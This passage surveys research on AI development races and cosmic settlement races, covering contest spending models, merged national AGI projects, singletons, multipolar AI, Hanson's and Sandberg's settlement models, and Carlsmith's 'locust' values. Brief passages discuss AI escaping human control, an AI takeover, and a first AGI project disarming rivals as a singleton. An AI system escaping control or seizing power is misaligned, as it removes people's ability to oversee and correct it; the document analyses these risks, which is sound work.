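One Western project would still have Chinese rivals. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese project compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and all four are equally effective. By the contest formula, each spends $18.75 billion, or $75 billion in total. If the American companies merge, each side spends $25 billion. Total spending falls to $50 billion, but the Chinese project spends a third more than before, because it now has a better chance of winning.

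A merger could also change what the rivals think they are competing for. China may see several companies selling software as a commercial threat, but it could see one government project as an attempt at military supremacy. If both sides come to value winning at more than $150 billion, they spend more than the four original competitors did.

The outcome is better if the merger gives the American side a large lead. When one side is three times as effective per dollar as the other, the two together spend only 37.5 percent of the prize, which would have to double in value before total spending returned to $75 billion. Davidson and Hadshar also think pooling American computing power might produce a lead long enough to allow a pause for safety work. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs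 to SpaceX. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a single American project could become slow and bureaucratic. A government that had centralized AI development to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

Rivals can attack the project as well as outspend it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* warns that if the United States tried to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage, China might obstruct the work, start a similar project or, in an extreme case, strike first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organization RAND, begins with a game in which the two countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. The possibility of a first strike makes the conflict worse. These losses are part of $C$,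 the cost of winning and keeping control, and they could easily exceed what the merger saved at home.

The advantage of winning the AI race may be smaller than governments think. Asia Society argues that AI development has no finish line, and that competitors would copy AGI as they copied nuclear weapons, over which the United States had a monopoly for only four years. A project that expects rivals to catch up has less reason to cut safety to finish a few months earlier. But governments that wrongly believe the advantage will last could still spend heavily and take risks to gain it. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that more countries may develop competitive AI, in which case a merger in the United States would cover a smaller part of the race.

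### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that its author describes as unfinished, considers the case where building AGI first gives a decisive advantage. If AGI could improve itself very quickly, the first project to build it might soon have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Whoever controlled the project would decide what happened next, which would in effect make the project a singleton.

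This requires fast, sustained progress with little outside help. The note doesn't say how likely that is. According to the note, a private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government could see what was happening and take over the company. Other countries could also resist a government project by threatening war or withholding the parts needed to make chips. An alliance would be harder to stop, since it would have more military power and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

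The note argues that this scenario strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies, because the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed in advance so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years so that people could design a better one with the help of more advanced AI.

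Countries left outside would have strong reasons to steal the model, cut corners on a rival project or attack. Forethought therefore proposes giving them large benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their independence. Credible assurances would be difficult to give because, like Olson's ruler, a project able to disarm every army would face no court that could enforce its promises. Its members might also ignore their own agreement's expiry date. Outsiders could more easily trust benefits they receive before the project becomes that powerful.

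### The case for several projects

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of putting one organization in charge of AGI. That organization could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. It might also stagnate, as large institutions often do when their rules multiply. Competition to lead it would favour ruthless people, and one accident or successful attack could affect everything that depended on it.

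Evidence from dictatorships partly supports the worry about ruthless leaders, since most threats to dictators come from inside their own regimes. An AGI project with one director would not be a dictatorship at first, but the more power the post carried, the more people would sacrifice to get it. Stagnation is harder to predict. A sole project might neglect improvements, as companies protected from competition have done, but slower progress could be an advantage when safety research is behind.

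*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) disputes that secrecy makes AI safe. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The essay proposes a large, open research effort in which scientists from many institutions could work on the most advanced AI. This would preserve outside criticism, but it would also make dangerous methods easier to copy.

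The aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one left investigators and other aircraft unharmed. AI developers can learn in the same way from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or an agent that deletes files, but not from a system that permanently escapes human control. Having several projects is therefore most valuable while mistakes are small enough to correct, and it becomes more dangerous as a single failure becomes harder to survive.

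Davidson and Hadshar think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the government designs whichever it chooses. A central project could do only the first, general stage of training and the safety tests, then give many companies access to the models to adapt them and compete for customers. Or several projects could continue, each needing approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. The shared project would avoid most of the duplicated training but leave one organization holding the strongest model. With separate projects, society would pay for similar training several times, but another developer could continue if one failed or abused its power.

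## How much of space a settlement race would burn or a sole owner neglect

Bostrom thought that rivals might burn up much of space's resources in a race to colonize it, an idea he took from the economist Robin Hanson. The prize would be far larger than any fishery or AI market. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a signal sent today could reach about 20 billion galaxies. Rivals might burn most of the resources in these galaxies or almost none, depending mainly on how much a settler gains by spending more than the others. A sole owner would have no reason to race, but it might leave the galaxies unused for a very long time, or forever.

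### A wildfire at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. A ship lands at an empty star, and its crew or machines build an economy from the material there. After a while the colony spends what it has on new ships, and those that survive the trip start colonies further out. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from far away, so the stars are open access and each goes to whoever lands first.

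Each colony has to trade growth against speed. If it stays longer, it can build more ships, but they leave later. Faster or tougher ships cost more, so it can build fewer of them. Let $R$ be the resources a colony has for building ships after growing for $s$ years, $C$ the cost of a ship, and $A$ the number of ships it must launch for one to survive the trip. The colony can then expect to start

$$G = \frac{R}{C A}$$

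new colonies. If the ships travel a distance $x$ at speed $v$, the settlers advance by $x$ every $s + x/v$ years.

Suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart, ships travel at half the speed of light, and half of them fail on the way. A colony can build two ships in 10 years or four in 20. Cautious settlers stay for 20 years, and each of their colonies starts two more. They advance 10 light-years every 40 years. Hasty settlers leave after 10 years, and each colony starts only one more, but they advance 10 light-years every 30 years. The hasty settlers reach a star 100 light-years away after 300 years, a century before the cautious ones. Settlers who left after only five years would die out, because each colony would start an average of 0.7 new ones.

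Over many generations, settlers who grow just enough to survive therefore come to dominate the frontier. Hanson proves that at a stable frontier each colony has, on average, exactly one successor. If it had more, some of its descendants could leave a little sooner and pull ahead. Nearly all the ships may fail, so settlers will devote a lot of resources to making them tougher. If one ordinary ship in a trillion would survive a trip, halving the risk per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, so a million of the tougher ships would produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

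Most settlers need not want to live this way at the start. Hanson's result requires only that settlers differ, colonies decide for themselves, descendants mostly keep their ancestors' habits, and the process lasts long enough. Settlers who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they chase the frontier instead of building anything that lasts.

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The settlers use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore anything that takes too long to extract. In Hanson's example, a hasty colony uses up only what it can turn into two ships in 10 years, which might be a tiny part of what its star system holds. Hanson suggests that such a wave could already have passed through our part of the galaxy, since astronomers see vast amounts of starlight and matter that nobody is using.

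People could also return to the burnt regions. In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson points out that if a few colonists stay behind, they can develop the leftover resources and resettle the abandoned stars nearby. He estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now, so he offers the race as only one possible future.

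Ord wrote in an online discussion that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of the resources a race would destroy, and that they are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. He thought most people who knew of the papers had missed this, as he once had, because of the suggestive title. He used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources, but after looking into the question, he put the chance at about 30 percent.

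By a rough calculation, the loss could be very small. At close to the speed of light, a race across our galaxy would take about 100,000 years. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so settlers who used all its light during the race would use one part in 100,000 of its lifetime output. Ord calculates that less than 0.1 percent of the mass of stars will ever become starlight. Settlers would therefore use less than a hundred-millionth of the energy in the star's mass. Future engineers might release much more of that energy. Matter falling into a black hole, for example, turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light.

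Ord also doubted that selection would have time to favor the hastiest settlers. He thought settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, so there would be few generations of settlement. He was less confident about trips between galaxies, which might need more stops. Hanson, by contrast, assumes that ships can't reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage and must stop often.

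### What extra speed costs

The race would be much more wasteful if settlers had to burn whole star systems to travel slightly faster than their rivals. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how fast they could go if they could turn matter entirely into energy. They make a fraction $f$ of their mass into probes and use the rest as fuel to launch them. Accelerating a mass $m$ to speed $v$ takes energy $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$. The energy needed equals the energy available when $(\gamma - 1)f = 1 - f$. This means that $\gamma = 1/f$, so the speed is

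$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

The table applies this to settlers with 100 tonnes of mass who build one-tonne probes.

| Share used as fuel | Speed | Probes | Years to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44c | 90 | 229,400 |
| 50% | 0.87c | 50 | 115,500 |
| 90% | 0.995c | 10 | 100,500 |
| 99% | 0.99995c | 1 | 100,005 |

Raising the fuel share from 50 to 90 percent cuts the number of probes by four-fifths and shortens the trip by 13 percent. Raising it from there to 99 percent cuts the remaining probes by nine-tenths and shortens the trip by only about 500 years.

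A probe also has to carry the fuel it needs to brake when it arrives. With a perfect rocket, it must start braking with 3.7 times the mass of its payload if it arrives at 0.87c, and 20 times if it arrives at 0.995c. Counting the launch as well, each tonne of payload takes about 7.5 tonnes of mass at 0.87c and 200 tonnes at 0.995c, so 15 percent more speed takes about 27 times as much mass. A probe that brakes from 0.87c with a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 times the mass of its payload.

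Dust sets another limit, because a grain that hits a probe at these speeds acts like a bomb. Sandberg assumes that a probe can't survive an impact with more energy than it takes to break the bonds holding it together. By this standard, a diamond probe needs a mass of at least 3.4 kilograms to survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain at 0.87c, and at least 31 kilograms at 0.995c. The thin gas between the stars also hits the probe as radiation. At about 0.997c, it would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

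Slower settlers could still go very far if they stopped to refuel. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at half the speed of light reaches only about half as far as one that refuels constantly, but stopping to refuel once every billion years makes up nearly all of the difference. Even a journey between distant galaxies might therefore involve only a few generations of settlers.

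Settlers still have a reason to race under these limits, because one who arrives a day before a rival can claim the whole star, but the limits restrict how much speed anyone can gain by using more resources. A 1,000-tonne probe travelling at 0.995c could brake and deliver about 50 tonnes. Sending one to each of 10 billion stars, Sandberg's rough figure for a galaxy, would take about $10^{17}$ kilograms of mass and fuel, less than 1/700,000 of the Moon's mass. Even if the launchers wasted 99 percent of their energy, the settlers would need only about 1/8,000 of the Moon's mass.

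If two groups start from the same place at the same time, Sandberg finds that the richer one can take everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same stars and using its extra resources to make them faster. Suppose each group builds half a tonne of probes, but the richer group has two tonnes of mass in total and the poorer group has one. The richer group's probes travel at 0.97c and the poorer group's at 0.87c, so the richer group reaches a star 1,000 light-years away about 120 years earlier. The poorer group could aim for fewer stars with faster probes, but if the richer group saw this, it could do the same and still win.

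A race this one-sided should waste little, but Sandberg notes that secrecy and unpredictable choices of target change this. The speed limit also changes this, because once both groups can reach it, neither gains from more fuel. Each may then send extra probes in case the other's probes fail, which could use up any amount of resources.

Rushing to launch can also be a mistake. In another of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes at 0.83c to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group limited to 0.55c would take 361 years, but it can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. It must spend at least 7 years gathering them, and at most 40. Better technology can also be worth waiting for. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Unlike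 settlers on the American frontier, rivals in space may do better by waiting until their technology has stopped improving.

Sandberg concludes that his results don't support the view that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources. But he warns that settlers too far apart to enforce rules on one another could still waste a great deal if they hadn't agreed on good rules beforehand.

### A contest over the next galaxy

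Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a similar view in the discussion that Ord joined. He thought settlers could send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed using a very small share of their resources, so burning more wouldn't help them. The computer engineer Wei Dai answered that they could use the extra resources to build more colony ships and warships rather than to gain speed.

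Wei Dai illustrated this with a simple contest. Two owners each hold half of a galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy of the same size by burning resources from the first. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the burning. An owner that burns $x$ while the other burns $y$ ends up with

$$\frac{1}{2} - x + \frac{x}{x + y}$$

galaxies. Burning a little more pays until $y/(x+y)^2 = 1$. Because the owners are alike, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. Together they destroy half of the first galaxy, which is a quarter of the total, and each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had simply split the second galaxy, each would have had a whole one.

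The loss depends on how large the second galaxy is, but with two owners and one round it can't exceed a third of the total. Let $V$ be the size of the second galaxy and $S$ the total amount burned. Owners won't burn a unit that gains them less than it costs, so $V(S - x)/S^2 \geq 1$ must hold for each owner, where $x$ is what that owner burns. Adding the two conditions gives $V/S \geq 2$, so $S$ is at most $V/2$. The owners also can't burn more than the first galaxy, so both galaxies together are worth at least $S + V$. The share they lose is therefore at most

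$$\frac{S}{S+V} \leq \frac{V/2}{V/2 + V} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This holds even if one owner starts with much more of the first galaxy than the other. If they start with equal shares, the losses are as follows.

| Size of the second galaxy, if the first is 1 | Amount burned | Share of the total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.1% |

When the prize is very large, the owners burn all their resources at home, but these are a small part of the total. A single-round race from one solar system to a whole galaxy could therefore waste very little of the total.

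The same argument shows that $n$ owners lose at most $(n-1)/(2n-1)$ of the total. This limit rises with the number of owners, to 47 percent for ten, but is always less than half.

Repeated rounds can increase the loss. Suppose the two owners keep competing for new galaxies, one at a time, and treat each round separately. They burn half a galaxy in each round, so after ten rounds they have burned 5 of the 11 galaxies, or 45 percent. Ten owners would burn nine-tenths of a galaxy in each round, and 82 percent of the total after ten rounds. Owners who thought ahead might save their resources for later rounds, or fight harder now because each galaxy they win helps them win the next.

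War could make even one round more wasteful. In Wei Dai's example, each owner keeps whatever it doesn't burn. If two equal owners could also seize each other's remaining resources, and everything left were divided in proportion to what each had burned, they would burn the entire first galaxy, or half of the total. This is less likely if defending a star takes far fewer resources than seizing it.

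All these numbers assume that doubling an owner's spending doubles its weight in the division. Greenblatt objects that it wouldn't. If doubling the spending raised that weight by only 1 percent, the two owners in the original example would together burn less than 1 percent of a galaxy, or about 0.4 percent of the total. Sandberg's physics supports Greenblatt on speed, because spending soon reaches a limit, but it may not support him on the number of ships, since twice as many ships might well give a settler twice the chance of holding a contested star.

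The number of rounds also depends on physics. Another participant argued that settlers would need time to turn matter into speed, and by then the frontier would be far away. Wei Dai replied that this holds only if settlers can launch directly across the universe or are slow to use up a star. If ships could travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and settlers could quickly turn stars into energy with small black holes, colonies along the way would keep finding new targets within range. Nobody in the exchange settled this. Ord also thought that sending more and more ships to win each system might be very wasteful, but he didn't know whether the tactic would work.

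### Racing first and using the stars later

Settlers can race for space without using up all the resources they gain. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, argued in 2012 that people who want to fill space with happy lives could expand almost as fast as rivals who care only about expansion. They would travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then use their resources for other things.

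The main disadvantage would be carrying instructions for what to do later. A probe already has to carry an AI, maps and a large store of technical knowledge, so the extra instructions might increase its stored data by one part in a billion. Shulman guessed that this would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. At that rate, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time its rivals had travelled 10 billion light-years, a much smaller gap than chance differences in the distances between stars would produce.

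If space went on forever, even this small handicap would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so the fastest settlers have limited time to outrun the others. Shulman also thought that computers could copy their goals with far fewer errors than animals copy their genes, so selection would have fewer differences to act on.

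In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share of the resources, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person who has it. Another reader worried that settlers might then have to spend all their resources defending what they had won.

Shulman accepted that patient settlers would burn resources too, whenever this let them claim more than they burned. They would have less reason to do so as space filled up, and none at the last stars. The last regions settled would hold much of the resources, because most of a sphere's volume is near its surface. If settlers burned everything within the first four-fifths of the distance they could reach, 49 percent of the resources would survive.

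Shulman's argument therefore weakens the case for a singleton, both because settlers with good aims can compete without giving them up and because even a fierce race may leave a large part of space intact. But it doesn't show that the race would burn only a small part, since patient settlers have to keep up with the others until the race is over.

### The cost of waiting

A sole owner could avoid the race by settling slowly, but Bostrom estimated in 2003 that our local supercluster of galaxies could support at least 10 trillion more human lives for every second sooner that people settled it, or about $10^{29}$ if computers could simulate human minds.

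These numbers are enormous, but so is the total. We can currently reach 16.5 billion light-years away, and that distance shrinks by about one light-year a year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5 billion, each year. Ord calculates the loss from longer delays, assuming the energy driving the universe's expansion stays constant.

| Delay | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
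|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

About three galaxies move out of reach each year, but an owner who waited a million years would lose only one in 5,000 of the reachable galaxies. Starlight would also go unused during the delay, but a Sun-like star emits only about one ten-billionth of its lifetime light each year. A sole owner whose bureaucracy delayed its first launch by 10,000 years would therefore lose almost nothing by these measures.

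Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. He argued that if people care about all the worthwhile lives the future could hold, reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. This favours a careful sole owner over hurried rivals, provided the owner actually reduces the risk.

People alive today might judge delay very differently. Someone who hopes to live long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps because medicine has learned to stop ageing, could lose that chance if settlement starts a century late. Bostrom accepted that anyone who counts only the interests of existing people would have to balance speed against safety.

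### Whether patience creates more than it loses

Some researchers have argued that using resources early would itself be the main waste. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) base this argument on Landauer's principle, under which a computer that erases one bit at temperature $T$ must use at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of empty space will reach its minimum, about $10^{30}$ times lower, and the same energy could then erase $10^{30}$ times as many bits.

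On this view, civilizations should claim their resources and then wait, as some animals sleep through a hot summer. This would take a great deal of coordination, because nobody could start early. Sandberg and colleagues assume that such civilizations coordinate as singletons would. If they are right about the physics, the case for central control is extremely strong, since impatient rivals could lose nearly everything even if their race burned very little. Sandberg had this figure in mind when he warned in his 2018 report that settlers might waste a great deal by using their resources too early.

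Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel dispute the argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They object that a computer doesn't have to send its waste heat into empty space. Suppose a civilization has a hot tank of gas and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and release its waste heat into the cold tank until the two temperatures are equal. The number of erasures depends only on the tanks, so it would be the same today as in a trillion years.

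The universe is full of such differences. Bennett and colleagues find that waiting for a colder sky becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. At that point everything it owns is at one temperature, and the colder sky is the only difference left to exploit. Waiting would then gain it much more than using each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came, which would yield very little. Even this advantage might disappear in a more realistic model of the universe.

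The reply seems right about the present, because the original argument depends on empty space being the only place to put waste heat. A civilization may still want to compute slowly, since slower computers waste less energy per step. But Hanson points out in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the dispute, that this is a reason to start as soon as possible. He adds that a civilization would have to stay fairly active anyway to watch for attacks.

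Without the factor of $10^{30}$, settlers lose little by using their resources early. The waste from a race is then mostly the resources they burn to win it, plus anything they destroy in fighting.

### Leaving the stars unused for good

A sole owner can do much more harm by never using the resources than by using them late. If it permanently leaves a tenth of the reachable galaxies idle, it loses as much as it would by waiting about half a billion years. Its leaders might lose interest, fear that distant colonies would rebel, or forbid settlement under a rule that nobody could later change. They might also want to keep the galaxies wild, which wouldn't count as waste by their own standard. They wouldn't leave galaxies idle to raise prices, because they would have no outside customers.

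If there were several independent civilizations, it would take only one willing civilization for space settlement to go ahead, just as it takes only one willing publisher for something to be published. If a singleton chose not to settle space, no one else could do it instead.

Ord's credence allows a rough comparison. If there is a 30 percent chance that a race would burn 60 percent of the resources and a 70 percent chance that it would burn 1 percent, the expected loss is about 19 percent. A sole owner that burned nothing would then do better only if its chance of permanently leaving everything unused, or using it for something worthless, was below 19 percent. That limit would be lower if rivals had already spent a lot fighting to become the owner. If a race would certainly burn only 1 percent, a sole owner would need to be more than 99 percent reliable to do better.

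Distance would eventually weaken any owner's control. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried neighbouring groups of galaxies so far apart that not even light can pass between them. Settlers in each group could then make their own decisions, and a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the rest. But if the owner had built the same bad rule into every settlement, the rule could outlast the owner, and no outsider could reach the settlements to change it.

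## Whether stopping a race takes a single authority

Settlers who race for the stars may use up some of the resources they are racing to claim, while a sole owner may leave the stars unused. If the rivals could agree not to race, they might avoid both losses without anyone ruling the others. The agreement would have to suit all of them, and they would have to trust one another to keep it.

### Futures that nobody chose

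Besides wasting resources, competition can change who survives and what they value. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. An area of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over it. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

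Suppose a valley can feed 100 hunter-gatherers or 1,000 farmers. Even if poor food makes each farmer half as good a fighter, the farmers together are five times as strong. People who prefer hunting can keep doing it only until their neighbours take up farming. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that no early farmer left a memoir describing this pressure. He considers the account plausible, which is enough to make the worry worth considering.

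Modern life seems freer from such pressure. Output has grown faster than population for two centuries, and countries can keep rules that put them at a disadvantage, such as tight limits on nuclear power. Assadi doubts that this will last. If technology stops improving, competition will have time to eliminate whatever works less well, and population may catch up with output. With digital minds, which could copy themselves, this could happen very fast. If the economy doubled every year while the number of digital workers doubled every month, average income per worker would fall to 1/2,048 of its original level after a year.

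By then, those workers might care only about work and be content with their world. Assadi therefore asks what people would have chosen before the change. Otherwise, competition could make any outcome look good by producing people who like it.

He describes three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help people win but hardly anyone wants. Or independent powers could agree on limits and enforce them on one another, as the fishers at Alanya did, and as countries did when they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finally, defence could have a strong advantage, so that holding a resource is much easier than seizing it. A group could then ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them.

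If nothing else can stop the pressure, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing:

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination} \mid \text{no government}) \times P(\text{no defence advantage} \mid \text{neither})$$

Assadi gives no estimates. Invented probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 percent give a result of 12 percent, which falls to 9.6 percent if there is also a 20 percent chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first. To get below 1 percent, someone would have to put each of the three probabilities at about 20 percent, or one of them close to zero.

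This is a lower bound because a world government might fail to stop the competition, or might collapse. The probabilities have to be conditional, as in the formula. Strong defences make conquest harder, so a world without a single government is more likely to have strong defences. Using the overall chance that defence is weak will therefore probably set the bound too high.

### Races that every rival would rather end

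In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is the negative-sum race, which leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative would. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, and the two owners in Wei Dai's example would both have done better to split the second galaxy without a fight. Since neither side wants the waste, the rivals can end the race by agreement, without a ruler. Carlsmith is optimistic that rivals will avoid many such races, partly because better technology may make agreements easier.

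Countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why even rational governments might do so, and Assadi applies Fearon's explanation to competition in general.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $10 billion. Both know that the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning. If they fight, the stronger country can expect $50 billion after costs and the weaker country $30 billion. Any division that gives the stronger country between $50 billion and $70 billion is therefore better for both than fighting.

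Private information can prevent such a deal. If the stronger country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, it will want at least $70 billion. If the weaker country thinks the chances are even, it will want at least $40 billion, and the territory isn't worth enough to satisfy both. Oil owners who disagreed about what their land was worth had the same difficulty. The stronger country could reveal its weapon, but its rival might then find a defence against it. Merely claiming to have one would prove nothing, since a country without a weapon could make the same claim.

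Even with no secrets, the countries may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose they split the territory 60–40, and the stronger country's share strengthens it enough to give it an 80 percent chance of winning a later war. The weaker country could then expect only $10 billion from fighting, so the stronger one could demand almost $90 billion. The weaker country foresees this and fights now, while it can still expect $30 billion. Both would have preferred a lasting 60–40 split.

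Inside a country, courts solve this problem by enforcing contracts. Assadi discusses several possible substitutes. One is for each side to deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement. In the example, the stronger country could gain almost $30 billion by breaking its promise, so the deposit would have to be at least that large. The deposit would also need a holder whom the stronger country could not threaten.

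Rivals might instead jointly build machines that enforce the agreement automatically, but each would worry that the other had tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked sound but was designed to give false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes and keep its real weapons. Some people expect advanced AIs to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because a neural network may be almost as hard to read as a brain. Technology could also make it easier either to share private information safely or to lie.

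An agreement that prevents all waste may still be very unfair. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai argues that some parties can credibly threaten to destroy everything, or to risk doing so, while more cautious or altruistic ones can't credibly make the same threats. Suppose a reckless power and a cautious one must divide 100 galaxies. The reckless power says that unless it gets its way, it will take a step with a 50 percent chance of destroying all the galaxies. If the galaxies survived, the two powers would split them evenly. The cautious power can therefore expect only 25 galaxies if it refuses, so it should accept any offer above 25. This lets the reckless power keep almost 75.

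Nobody burns any resources, and most of the cautious power's loss is a transfer. But by the cautious power's own standard, half of what it would have had now serves someone else's aims. The threat works only if the reckless power would carry it out. If the reckless power wanted the galaxies just as much, it would be risking its own share too, and the cautious power might not believe the threat.

### Rivals who want to burn the stars

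Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is that good values may lose even when nobody is racing wastefully. Many people who think about the long-term future assume that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their competitors. The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term for this, the strategy-stealing assumption, to the debate in 2019. Shulman's patient settlers rely on this assumption when they race like their rivals and save their own aims for later.

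Copying works less well against what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which prize growth and consumption of resources for their own sake. A settler with these values has no other use for a galaxy, so it might burn most of one to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted the galaxy for anything else would find that absurd.

In Wei Dai's contest, burning more of the first galaxy wins more of the second. A locust loses nothing by burning, so it burns its whole half of the first galaxy. The ordinary owner's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy.

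| Ordinary owner's rival | Rival burns | Ordinary owner burns | Its share of the second galaxy | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary owner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| A locust | 0.50 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |
| A locust that it copies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

The ordinary owner can win half of the second galaxy by copying the locust, but it ends up with less than if it had let the locust take more of that galaxy. The strategy benefits only an owner that enjoys burning resources.

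Carlsmith argues that an agreement can't solve this because the locust likes what the agreement would stop. That may go slightly too far, since the ordinary owner in the example could offer the locust the same 71 percent of the second galaxy without a contest and keep 0.79 of a galaxy instead of 0.59. The locust would lose nothing by accepting. But it would still burn everything it held, and would have more to burn in the next contest. No deal that both of them wanted would save the locust's galaxies, so anyone who wants to save them has to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful.

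Carlsmith lists other ways for the assumption to fail. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal, or may have to protect fragile human bodies. They may spend resources to make sure their descendants share their values, while a rival doesn't care. They may also stop to think before acting. Ryan Greenblatt added that a race to launch space probes could particularly disadvantage people who want more time to reflect.

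In answer to a question, Carlsmith admitted that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose whichever rival would be hardest to beat. Real competition might never produce a locust. But he thinks it faces gradual pressure in that direction, since people who come to love growth for its own sake may do better than those who only find it useful.

Carlsmith isn't sure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would probably need great intelligence to build spaceships and defeat other locusts, and intelligence may bring consciousness with it. Their world could also be as varied as an ecosystem. If it would be worth 40 percent as much as a good world, only 60 percent of the value of what the locusts take would be lost. Carlsmith still wouldn't let competition run freely, because he finds it plausible that such a world would be really bad.

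### When holding is cheaper than seizing

Greenblatt replied that locusts would probably destroy much less than Carlsmith feared. He thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space in most respects, so that whoever reached resources first could hold them easily. He therefore estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value on average.

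Greenblatt's estimate seems to count nothing as lost if defence is easy and everything as lost if it isn't. But locusts would keep any stars they reached first, however good everyone's defences were. If they took 10 percent of the stars in worlds where defence is easy and half in worlds where it isn't, the average loss would be 18 percent. That is close to Greenblatt's total, but almost half of it comes from worlds where defence is easy.

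Distance is one reason to expect defenders to have an advantage. An attacker one light-year away sees where its target was a year ago, and its laser takes another year to arrive. If the target changes its speed by only one metre per second during those two years, it could be 63,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected, about five times the width of the Earth.

The discussion of Carlsmith's talk also produced the strong counter-argument that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. *Ground to Dust* (2025) examines how collisions could spread through one such structure, a dense swarm of solar collectors around a star, and warns against imagining huge structures as almost indestructible. If one hit could start a chain of collisions, as it could in Earth orbit, an attacker might destroy far more than it could hit directly.

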